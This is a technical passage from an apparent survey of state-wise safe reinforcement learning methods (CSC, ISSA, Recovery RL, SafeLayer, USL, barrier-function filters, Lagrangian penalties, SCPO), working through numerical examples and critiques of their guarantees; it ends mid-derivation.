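where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability under the policy and $D(a)$ is its share of the records in that state. Suppose actions A and B both have a target of 0.10, $\alpha$ is 0.1, the policy chooses A 80% of the time, and the records contain each equally often. The critic then rates A at 0.16 and B at 0.04. The policy's average is 0.136, which is pessimistic as intended, but the estimate for B is too low. This matters because the loop checks single actions. With a threshold of 0.05 it would reject A and execute B, although both are equally risky.

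The threshold changes during training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability per episode and $\hat{V}_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat{V}_C = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous round had more failures than permitted, the threshold is negative, and no probability is low enough to pass.

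In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues run the loop for 100 iterations and execute the passing action with the lowest estimated risk. If none passes, they execute the action with the lowest estimate. Read literally, this procedure always selects the draw with the lowest estimated risk, so the threshold has no effect on the executed action. The limit $\chi$ still affects training because the policy update also uses it.

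The main theorem bounds the expected probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability,

$$V_C \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimation, $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average change in risk, over all states, from taking the new policy's actions for one step. The last term can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $A_{\max} = 0.01$ it is about 14, which is useless as a limit on a probability unless $\Delta$ is about 0.14 or more. The theorem also concerns the expected failures of an episode, not every step, which is why the "no" in the survey's table is right.

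A second theorem covers the speed of learning, and a third bounds total failures. If $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the failure bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training at most doubles it. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, so it gives no finite limit for a robot with continuous states.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Even with $\chi = 0$, there were "quite a few failures", which the paper attributes mainly to the critic's errors early in training. On average, failures fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

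### ISSA

Drawing again ignores where the rejected action was. The Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA) instead searches outwards from it, using a simulator to check each candidate against a safety index. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a 2021 version that assumed almost continuous time. The search has four steps:

1. Choose several random directions from the rejected action.
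2. Move along each direction, doubling the step until a candidate passes or leaves the permitted range.
3. Where a candidate passes, halve the interval between it and the last failure repeatedly to locate the boundary.
4. Execute the safe boundary action closest to the original proposal.

For example, suppose the policy proposes 8 on a scale from −10 to 10, and only actions up to 2.8 are safe. With a first step of 0.5, the search tries 7.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 0.5, of which only 0.5 is safe. Halving the interval between 0.5 and 4.5 six times places the boundary between 2.75 and 2.8125, so ISSA executes 2.75 after ten simulator queries. It is debatable whether ISSA samples or optimises, because it picks the closest candidate.

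The growing steps can jump over a narrow safe region. If only actions between 2 and 4 were safe, the same search would go from 4.5 to 0.5 and miss them all. So when every direction fails, ISSA samples the whole action space on an increasingly fine grid until it finds a safe action, and then searches the line between that action and the proposed action.

The proof that this fallback succeeds depends on the inference that if one safe action exists, a small box of safe actions surrounds it or lies nearby. This inference fails for the car at 40 metres, which has exactly one safe action. The safety proof also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time and that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits.

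The simulation must cover the full time until the robot's next decision. In a toy problem with steps of 0.01 seconds, Zhao and colleagues compared a check that simulated the full step with one that simulated only 0.00001 seconds. The safety index fell steadily below zero with the full-step check but suddenly jumped to a large positive value with the shorter one. The 2024 version also adds a rule that stops a robot already too close to an obstacle from circling it forever.

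ISSA had no violations in eight Safety Gym environments, while Constrained Policy Optimization violated the constraint in all eight even with a budget of zero. On average, ISSA earned 95% of the reward of three other safe methods. Its reward relative to unconstrained PPO depended on the task. It earned 8% more in one navigation task and 27% less when pushing a box among four hazards. ISSA avoided violations with exact predictions, because it queried the same physics simulator that the robot was moving in. A digital twin of a real machine would not predict the machine's motion exactly.

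The number of directions determines how often the first search succeeds and how long it takes:

| Robot | Directions | Searches that found a safe action | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 2 control variables | 3 | 96.2% | 0.023 s |
| Point robot, 2 control variables | 10 | 100% | 0.076 s |
| Four-legged robot, 12 control variables | 3 | 80.2% | 0.068 s |
| Four-legged robot, 12 control variables | 20 | 98.1% | 0.461 s |
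| Four-legged robot, 12 control variables | 100 | 100% | 2.190 s |

These times are for searching one direction after another. The directions are independent, so a computer can search them in parallel. Searching more directions also yields safe actions closer to the proposed action. In one point-robot task, searching 3 directions instead of 10 reduced the reward by 26%.

### RTS

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chao and colleagues, 2020) checks whole plans instead of single actions. Before training, it uses a known but uncertain model of the robot to compute the forward reachable set for a continuous family of trajectories that the robot could track. During training and operation, the agent chooses a trajectory from this family. If the choice is unsafe, RTS looks for another one. The survey's table lists this search as trajectory sampling.

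Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres ahead. It chooses among plans of the form "change to speed $v$ over one second, then brake to a stop". Its braking deceleration is uncertain, between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. A plan with $v = 14$ could take the car $12 + 24.5 = 36.5$ metres, so it fails. A plan with $v = 12$ takes it at most $11 + 18 = 29$ metres and passes.

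The slow calculation does not depend on where the wall is, so the designer can do it in advance, and the car only has to compare the results with obstacles while driving. Plans that end in a stop also provide a fallback, because if no new plan passes, the car can finish the old one, which has already passed. However, the agent can only do what the family of plans allows, so it can never learn to steer around the wall if every plan keeps to the lane.

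A 2022 follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, estimates reachable sets from data when the robot's model is unknown. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) also uses the abbreviation RTS, but for a different method.

### Random and failsafe replacements

A method can also replace the action after the first rejection, without sampling from the policy again. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of replacement. The method either draws an action uniformly at random from the verified safe set or switches to a failsafe controller. Random replacement requires computing the safe set, or at least sampling from it. When that takes too long, the failsafe controller is the only feasible option.

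The controller's behavior depends on the machine. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff use reachability analysis to ensure that a robot arm stops completely before a person is within its range. For automated driving, Wang and Althoff pair the agent's intended trajectory with a fail-safe one.

The switch has to happen while the failsafe can still work. According to *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), switching at the edge of the recoverable states guarantees safety, although it may not give the best performance. Waiting until the edge of the states that are only safe now does not guarantee safety, as the example of the car 30 metres from the wall shows.

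### Recovery RL

If nobody can write a failsafe controller, the agent can try to learn one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, while the recovery policy is trained to minimise a critic's estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation. If this estimate is above a threshold for the task policy's proposed action, the recovery policy acts instead.

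The critic estimates an action's risk assuming that the task and recovery policies will together control the robot afterwards. As the recovery policy gets better at escaping danger, the same action therefore becomes less risky, and the task policy has more actions to choose from.

Replacing actions complicates learning. Suppose a car's task policy proposes "hold speed" near a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the training data recorded "brake", the task policy would never learn the result of proposing "hold speed" there, and might keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. In the task policy's training data, "hold speed" is then followed by the car slowing down near walls, so the policy can learn whether to propose it.

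Unlike CSC, Recovery RL requires examples of violations before training starts. People can collect them under supervision or reuse failures from other tasks. A count of violations during training does not include these earlier ones.

Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot avoiding obstacles from camera images. Because this measure combines successes and violations, it does not show whether violations were rare enough for a particular use.

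The same critic decides when to switch to the recovery policy and trains that policy, so one error in the critic can cause both to fail. The method's experiments cannot rule this out. If the critic rates an icy road as safe, the recovery policy takes over too late and may also have learned to steer onto the ice. The switching rule also does not check the recovery action against the threshold.

### Action masking

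Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses one. When the set of actions is finite, the method checks each action, assigns zero probability to those that fail the check, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.2, holds speed with 0.7, brakes gently with 0.08 and brakes hard with 0.02. Only the two braking actions pass the check, and hard braking has the lower estimated risk.

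| Rule | Brakes gently | Brakes hard | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw again until one passes | 80% | 20% | 10 on average |
| Mask | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Replace with a random safe action | 53% | 47% | Up to 4 |
| Replace with a failsafe (hard braking) | 8% | 92% | 1 |
| Take the least risky of 100 draws, as in CSC | 13% | 87% | Up to 100 |

Resampling and masking give the same distribution of executed actions, because both keep the policy's relative preferences among safe actions. Masking also lets the learner use the probabilities the agent actually chose from. The failsafe needs the least computation but overrides the policy's preferences almost completely.

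In a continuous action space, masking needs a description of the whole safe set. This is easy for the car at 45 metres, where braking must lie between 3.63 and 5. The policy can output a number from −1 to 1, which the method can rescale to this interval, so that 0 means braking at about 4.3. Masking is harder if the car may steer left or right but not go straight ahead, because the safe set then has a gap in the middle. Krasowski and colleagues describe their formulation of masking for continuous actions as the first.

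### Choosing a mechanism

Masking suits a short list of actions that the method can check quickly. In a continuous space with a few dimensions, sampling another action or searching from the rejected one is often practical, but more dimensions can make both much slower. With 12 control variables, if half of each variable's range is safe independently of the others, only one action in 4,096 is safe. Zhao and colleagues tested their boundary search on an artificial problem of this kind and kept its running time almost constant as dimensions increased only by searching in parallel. Taking the replacement action from a failsafe controller or a recovery policy avoids the search.

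A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 0.1 seconds for each, so the 0.461-second search in the table above would be too slow without parallel computing. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises CSC's sampling because it is time-consuming and may reduce reward.

If the check never accepts an unsafe action and a safe fallback always exists, all of these mechanisms are safe, and the choice affects only reward and speed (a later section compares replacement and masking experimentally). If the check is a learned critic, drawing more actions can make the agent less safe. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each draw has about a 5% chance of an estimate below 0.05. Over 100 draws, the chance of at least one such estimate is over 99%, so the loop almost always finds an unsafe action that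 passes the check. A neural network's errors on similar actions are usually correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

Training logs can show several of these problems. A high rejection rate means the policy has not learned the constraint or the check is too strict. A robot that stands still with no violations and no reward may be in a deadlock, where the failsafe brakes each time the policy proposes driving forward. A random safe action can sometimes get the robot moving again.

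Wrongly approved actions are harder to spot, because a critic that approves every action has a rejection rate of zero. The designer has to compare the critic's risk estimates with what happened after the approved actions. If the critic gave a group of actions a 2% risk of failure within the episode, and 6% of them led to failure, it underestimates the risk. Checking estimates for rare failures takes a lot of data, because 100 approved actions with a true risk of 2% each would still produce no failure about 13% of the time.

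## Enforcement by optimising each action

Action optimisation changes an unsafe proposal as little as possible. In its usual form, the method solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s,a) \le w$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the policy's proposal and $c(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of action $a$ in state $s$. A safe proposal passes unchanged. An unsafe one moves to the nearest action that meets the limit, which is its projection onto the safe set.

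### Solving one by hand

Suppose a robot has two motors and its policy proposes the commands (1, 0). The estimated cost is $a_1 + a_2$ and the limit is 0.5, so the proposal exceeds the limit by 0.5. Both commands affect the cost equally, so the smallest change that meets the limit lowers each by 0.25, giving (0.75, −0.25). Lowering only the first command, to (0.5, 0), would also meet the limit, but it moves the action a Euclidean distance of 0.5 instead of about 0.35.

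This calculation is simple because the estimated cost is linear. Suppose the true cost also includes a curvature term equal to 0.4 times the squared distance between the chosen action and the proposed one. That squared distance is $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$, so the term adds 0.05. The true cost is then 0.55, and the action that was estimated to be safe violates the limit.

| Correction | Action executed | True cost |
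|---|---|---|
| One linear step | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.55 |
| A second linear step from there | (0.719, −0.281) | 0.501 |
| One linear step, with the limit tightened to 0.43 | (0.715, −0.285) | 0.495 |

The second step uses the slope of the true cost at the corrected action. It gets much closer to the limit, but with this kind of curvature every further step would also end slightly above it. Tightening the limit prevents this if the designer knows how large the curvature can be. With curvature of the opposite sign, the first correction would have a cost of 0.45, which is safe but further from the proposal than necessary.

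Projection also leaves no margin for other errors. The safe action nearest to an unsafe proposal lies on the edge of the estimated safe set, so even a small underestimate of that action's cost causes a violation. An action drawn at random from that set usually lies further inside.

### One linear step: SafeLayer and LPG

SafeLayer's linear model predicts the next safety reading as $\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$, where $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading and $g(s)$ is a learned vector. The correction then has a closed form:

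$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g^\top a_{\text{prop}} + \bar c - w}{g^\top g}\right\}, \qquad a = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g$$

In the two-motor example, $g = (1,1)$ and $\bar c = 0$, so $\lambda = 0.5/2 = 0.25$, as before. Dalal and colleagues note that the whole layer takes three lines of code.

A guarantee would first break at the linearisation step. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. Suppose a robot is heading diagonally into a corner, the proposed action is (1, 1), and each component must be at most 0.5. The formula corrects for only one wall, so the robot executes (0.5, 1) and still exceeds the other limit. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no trouble in their tasks. For systems where constraints intersect, they suggest learning one combined reading, such as the distance to the nearer wall.

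The formula also doesn't include the motors' limits, so it can give a command they can't carry out. Suppose commands can range from −1 to 1, the policy proposes 0.5, the predicted reading is 0.2 too high, and $g$ is only 0.05. The formula gives a command of −3.5, but the lowest possible command, −1, reduces the predicted reading by only 0.075. This can easily happen in systems with inertia, because a force hardly changes a robot's position within one step.

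Slack in the limit helps with both inertia and linearisation errors, and the experiments used a lot of it. In two of the four simulated tasks, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the other two, a spaceship had to avoid walls, with a slack of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. The ten runs of each task had no violations, but only contact with the real boundary counted as a violation. The results therefore support the layer combined with the slack, but do not show that the linear model kept the system within the layer's tighter limits.

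The researchers counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode, so the count does not directly cover exploratory actions. It also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to train the linear model. Those episodes ended early whenever the agent broke a constraint. When the agent instead repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions were more accurate but the safety layer worked less well, so the choice of training data mattered more than the model's accuracy on it.

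Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, apply the same kind of layer to a cumulative constraint. Their method, LPG, starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets a budget $d_0$, and spreads the unspent part over future steps. If $D_B$ is the baseline's expected discounted cost, each step gets the allowance

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - D_B)$$

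With $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 10 and a baseline cost of 6, the allowance per step is 0.04. An action passes if it raises the expected future cost by at most 0.04 compared with the baseline's action in the same state. Even if every action raises it by the full 0.04, the discounted increases add up to 4, the difference between the budget and the baseline cost.

LPG estimates the increase with a linear approximation around the baseline's action, whereas the formula in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the proposed action. If the baseline's action is (0, 0), the slope there is (1, 1) and the allowance is 0.5, the proposal (1, 0) again becomes (0.75, −0.25). But if the curvature term depends on the distance from the baseline's action, it adds 0.25 instead of 0.05. The approximation is therefore least reliable for policies that have moved far from the baseline.

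The paper's closed-form solution has a sign error. It adds the correction, but the derivation requires subtracting it. With the plus sign, the example would give (1.25, 0.25) and raise the linear cost to 1.5.

Even without approximation errors, LPG's guarantee would cover only the total cost. In one of its simulated tasks, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The threshold is 50 per 200-step episode, so a robot that exceeds the speed limit for a quarter of each episode meets the constraint.

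The guarantee also depends on the learned estimates of future cost and on the baseline being within budget. In the standard simulated tasks, LPG quickly brought the cost below the threshold. In a simulated navigation task, however, the cost settled above the threshold for every algorithm tested, including LPG. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and randomness, and suggest that the threshold may have been too strict. They also ran the policy on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people, an encouraging result but only weak evidence about rare failures.

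### Small steps: USL

A method can avoid relying on one linear approximation by taking small steps and checking the slope after each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, do this with a safety critic $Q_C$. Their method, USL, repeats the update

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a \max\{0,\ Q_C(s,a^k) - \delta\}$$

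until the critic's estimate is at or below the limit $\delta$, or until it has taken $K$ steps. $Z_k$ is the size of the largest component of the gradient, so no part of the action changes by more than $\eta$ per step. The experiments use $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 20$.

In the two-motor example with curvature, five steps lead to (0.75, −0.25), where the cost is still 0.55. A sixth step leads to (0.7, −0.3), where the cost is 0.472. USL handles the curvature here because the critic models it correctly. Because the step size is fixed, the last step takes the cost slightly below the limit.

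The update can fail even with an accurate critic. Twenty steps of 0.05 can change a command by at most 1. Suppose −1 means full braking and 1 means full acceleration. The car that is 45 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second must brake at −0.73 or harder. If its policy proposes 1, twenty steps only bring the command down to 0, and the car coasts towards the wall. The update can also get stuck. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the critic gives steering straight the worst value, the slope of the critic's output there is zero, so the update has no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not always converge, even to a local optimum.

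Critic error is the other weakness. Even a perfect critic would not guarantee safety in the experiments, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the threshold $\delta$ is 0.1. An action with a 10% chance of an unsafe next step, and no risk afterwards, would pass.

To keep the proposals close to the safe set, USL also trains the policy with a penalty on the critic's estimate. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a four-legged robot with a speed limit and a quadrotor that had to follow a path inside a permitted area:

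| Version | Unsafe steps, speed limit | Unsafe steps, path | Reward, path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95.3% | 24.2% | 244.8 |
| Correction only | 38.9% | 0.62% | 211.9 |
| Penalty only | 5.1% | 0.49% | 242.3 |
| Both | 0.63% | 0.09% | 241.7 |

Without the penalty, the four-legged robot's proposed actions were probably too far from any safe action for the correction to reach one. On the path task, correction alone removed most violations but reduced the reward by about 13%. The full method took about 2.5 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for 400 decisions a second, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for SafeLayer and 0.5 for an unconstrained policy.

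### Corrections from a model of the system

RL-CBF predicts the next state $s'$ as $\tilde f(s) + \tilde g(s)a + \tilde d(s)$. The designer knows the first two terms, and a Gaussian process learns the third from data. With a barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive on the safe side, an action passes if

$$h(s') \ge (1-\rho)\,h(s)$$

so $h$ may lose at most a share $\rho$ of its value in one step.

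For the car, the four-second rule gives the barrier function $h = \text{gap} - 4v$. At 20 metres per second and 100 metres from the wall, $h$ is 20. After one second with acceleration $a$, the speed is $20 + a$ and the gap is $80 - a/2$, so $h$ becomes $-4.5a$. With $\rho = 1$, the car may hold its speed. With $\rho = 0.5$, $h$ must stay at or above 10, so braking at 2.2 metres per second squared replaces a proposal to hold speed. If the Gaussian process estimates that a downhill slope adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the acceleration, planning for 0.5 raises the braking to 2.7.

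The constraint in this example is exactly linear in $a$, so there is no linearisation error. Finding the closest safe action is then a quadratic programme (minimising a squared distance under linear constraints), which a standard solver handles quickly. The braking-distance function contains $v^2$, so using it would make the constraint curved, and linearising it would introduce an error.

RL-CBF's guarantee requires a well-calibrated Gaussian process and dynamics of the assumed form, in which the learned term depends only on the state. The learned term can therefore describe a slope, but not brakes that deliver only 80% of the commanded force, because that error depends on the action.

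The programme can also have no solution. At 30 metres per second and 120 metres from the wall, $h$ is 0, and even full braking lowers it to −7.5 after one second. The car could still stop, since it needs only 90 metres, but no action meets the constraint. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the constraint for a large penalty. The controller always returns an action, but the guarantee does not hold at steps where the constraint is violated.

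By specialising, ShieldNN can use a known cost function and so avoid critic error. Its weakness is that its guarantee covers only the kinematic bicycle model of a car, which has no limit on tyre grip. The model treats a turn with a radius of 20 metres at 20 metres per second as possible. That turn requires a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity, and an ordinary car would slide. The guarantee therefore applies to a real car only at speeds and on turns where the tyres hold.

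MIND models the system with a neural network, which makes the constraint neither linear nor smoothly curved. Many networks consist of units that output $\max\{0, x\}$. Each unit is either on or off, and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear. A mixed-integer programme represents the pattern with yes-or-no variables and searches over them together with the action.

For example, suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead, its steering command $a$ is 0.1, and the predicted cost is $1 - |a|$ with a limit of 0.6. A barrier on the right prevents commands above 0.3. Following the slope from 0.1 stops at 0.3, where the cost is still 0.7. A mixed-integer programme also searches the branch where $a$ is negative, and returns −0.4, where the cost meets the limit.

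This search can be slow, because a network with 20 units has up to about a million patterns. Solvers rule out many of them without checking each one, but the search still tends to get harder quickly as the network grows. The solution is also exact only for the network's estimate of the cost. If the true cost is $1.1 - |a|$, the command −0.4 has a cost of 0.7 and breaks the limit.

### Whether correction costs reward

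Correcting actions can prevent the learner from telling, from the reward alone, which of its proposals were safe. In the two-motor example with linear costs, the proposals (0.75, −0.25), (1, 0) and (1.25, 0.25) all lead to the same executed action and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the one that was already safe. It can therefore earn a high reward while still proposing unsafe actions, which would be executed if the correcting layer were removed.

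Zhang and colleagues also object that projection ensures an action is feasible but not that it earns the best reward, and they call the lower reward on the path task an inherent flaw of projection. By contrast, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a sufficiently permissive safety filter, their term for a layer that overrides unsafe actions, does not lower the reward that learning can eventually reach.

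Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. They treat the filter as part of the environment. In state $s$, the learner proposes $a$, the environment executes the filtered action $\phi(s,a)$, and the learner receives the reward for the executed action.

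The theorem has three parts:

1. Every training run stays in $\Omega^*$, whatever the learner proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

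The third part follows from comparing the available choices. Suppose a car near a wall has three actions, and only the two kinds of braking are safe. For simplicity, count only the immediate reward:

| Proposal | Reward without a filter | Reward with a perfect filter | Reward with an overcautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 (unsafe) | 4 (brakes hard) | 4 (brakes hard) |
| Brake gently | 6 | 6 | 4 (brakes hard) |
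| Brake hard | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The perfect filter allows every safe action and no others, so the best reward is 6, the same as for a learner that chooses only among safe actions. In the full proof, the two problems therefore have the same equations for the optimal long-term value, and those equations have only one solution. The overcautious filter removes gentle braking, so the best reward is lower however long the learner trains.

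The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy. An unconstrained learner could still get a reward of 10, so the theorem does not imply that safety leaves the achievable reward unchanged. The theorem also applies to a filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with hard braking instead of projecting it, although projection may yield more reward before the policy has converged.

Most of the methods above do not meet the theorem's conditions. The filter must be perfect, which rules out approximate critics, linear models and barrier functions that mark only part of $\Omega^*$, such as the four-second rule. The filter and the dynamics must also stay the same throughout training, but USL updates its critic, LPG its baseline and RL-CBF its Gaussian process. Every episode must start in $\Omega^*$, and the filter must remain in place after training. The convergence result also assumes that the algorithm's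 other requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold with the filter in use.

It also matters which action the learner stores with each outcome. In the theorem, the learner stores its proposed action with the outcome of the executed action, as Recovery RL does. USL's published algorithm stores the corrected action instead, so in the car example its learner might keep proposing "hold speed" and receive 4 for braking hard instead of 6 for braking gently. This may explain part of the reward that correction alone lost on the path task. If so, that part of the loss comes from how the method learns and is not inherent in projection.

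Designers can also penalise the learner for each correction, in proportion to its size, which gives it a reason to propose safe actions. With a perfect filter, this penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and is never corrected.

Oh and colleagues tested their claims on two simulated driving tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and following a circle inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter for systems with 40 or more observed variables, so they trained a fallback policy and a safety value by reinforcement learning. One filter used the learned value directly. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car slowed almost to a stop without a violation.

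The simulating filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The learned-value filter had some, but fewer than either baseline, which were Constrained Policy Optimization and a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filters matched or exceeded the baselines' rewards within the same number of training steps. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher reward. Dalal and colleagues had found a similar benefit in their spaceship tasks, which the agent learned only with the safety layer. In both studies a violation ended the episode, so a filter also gave the learner more time to collect reward. The advantage could be smaller in tasks that continue after a violation.

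These experiments are good evidence that filtering need not hurt learning, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The best safe reward in the two tasks is unknown, so matching the baselines does not show that the filtered policies reached it. Both filters switch to a fallback action, so the experiments do not test projection. Training the fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the driving policies, and the violation counts do not include this training.

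## Enforcement by optimising the policy

Policy optimisation applies the constraint during training, so if the trained policy still proposes an unsafe action, the machine usually executes it. Recovery RL and the "Stability" method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which the survey's table also lists under policy optimisation, have a recovery policy or a certified region to fall back on. The methods below have neither, but they need no correction at run time, so the policy acts as quickly as an ordinary one.

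### The Lagrangian penalty

The simplest version puts a price on cost. The learner subtracts from the reward a multiplier $\lambda$ times the cost in excess of a budget $d$, and adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the step size $\alpha$.

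Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a forbidden zone or a safe route. The shortcut returns 10 but incurs a cost of 1 for one violation, while the safe route returns 4. With a budget of zero, the shortcut is worth $10 - \lambda$ and the safe route 4, so the safe route is better only once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 6. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, the robot takes the shortcut at least six times before switching to the safe route. Safety under this method is therefore asymptotic at best. The multiplier never falls, because the cost cannot go below the budget of zero.

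With a budget of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.5 after each trip through the zone and falls by 0.5 after each safe trip. It hovers around 6, and the robot goes through the zone on about half its trips. The average cost is then 0.5, which meets the budget, but each trip through the zone still breaks the state-wise limit.

The "Lagrangian" entry in the survey's table refers to *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, by Bohez and colleagues (2019). According to Zhao and colleagues, its method adds a sum of constraint penalties, weighted by the multiplier, to the reward. They write that this method and similar ones are claimed to be state-wise safe but have no theoretical guarantee and do not reach near-zero violations in practice.

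The problem arises because all states share one multiplier. Suppose the robot passes two forbidden corners on each trip, and cutting the first gains 2 while cutting the second gains 6. With a budget of one violation per trip, any multiplier between 2 and 6 satisfies the update rule, and the robot cuts only the second corner. Its total stays within the budget, but it violates the limit at that corner on every trip.

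Raising the multiplier to 7 would stop both violations, but the same multiplier would then apply in every state. Suppose that passing through a harmless doorway is worth 1, and that the robot's inaccurate critic estimates the risk of a violation there at 20%. The expected penalty is $7 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, which exceeds 1, so the robot does not go through. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained with a single multiplier is typically overly cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

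### A multiplier for each state

SSAC, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ that depends on the state. It also replaces the raw cost with a safety index $\phi$ that the designer supplies, and asks that each step satisfy

$$\phi(s') \le \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\ 0\}$$

UAISSA checks almost the same condition before each action. SSAC uses it only as a training signal.

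For example, the four-second rule for the car uses $\phi = 4v - \text{gap}$. At 20 metres per second and 82 metres from the wall, $\phi$ is −2. If the car holds its speed for a second, $\phi$ rises to 18 and breaks the condition. If it instead brakes at $a$ metres per second squared, $\phi$ becomes $18 - 4.5a$, so $a$ must be at least 4. In this state the multiplier grows until the policy brakes that hard. At 200 metres from the wall, holding speed for a second doesn't break the condition, so the multiplier can stay at zero.

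The index also lets the learner learn from mistakes that do not cause a crash. After a second at constant speed, the car is 62 metres from the wall and needs only 40 to stop, so the learner receives the penalty without crashing. With a raw collision cost, it would learn nothing until it hit the wall.

If the index is badly chosen, no multiplier can help. Under the two-second rule, for example, the car can reach states where even full braking breaks the condition. FAC-SIS, a related method also by Ma and colleagues, therefore adjusts the index's parameters while it trains the policy, to make such increases in $\phi$ rarer. For the car, this could mean lengthening the two-second rule towards four seconds.

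Ma and colleagues report that the converged policies of both methods had no violations in their own tests, which is encouraging but covers only the environments they chose. In a later comparison by Zhao and colleagues, FAC, which also has a multiplier network but does not learn a safety index, failed to reach near-zero cost. This result does not transfer directly to SSAC or FAC-SIS, but it suggests that a multiplier for each state is not enough by itself.

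### Searching for a better cost function

AutoCost (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) changes the cost function instead of the multiplier. In many tasks the cost is zero right up to the edge of a hazard, so a policy incurs no cost for moving the agent along the edge, where a small error would take it inside. A cost that begins half a metre outside the hazard would penalise the agent before it reaches the edge.

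AutoCost finds such a function by evolutionary search. Each candidate is a small neural network that defines a cost. The method trains agents on the candidates, keeps the candidates that led to the best results, and varies them to produce the next generation. With 20 candidates per generation and ten generations, this would take 200 training runs.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the evolved costs led to near-zero violations in experiments, but the method has no theoretical guarantee and requires extensive computation. That much computation is practical in a fast simulator. On hardware, every poor candidate cost function would produce an agent that violates the constraint while it trains.

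### SCPO: turning the worst step into a sum

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) directly limits the largest cost in an episode, without a multiplier that drifts during training. Zhao and colleagues estimate that using a separate constraint for each step would make computation grow nearly as fast as the cube of the episode's length.

The difficulty is that reinforcement learning is built around sums, and a maximum is not a sum. SCPO gets around this by recording the largest cost so far, $M_t$, and counting only the increases:

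$$D_t = \max\{C_t - M_t,\ 0\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t$$

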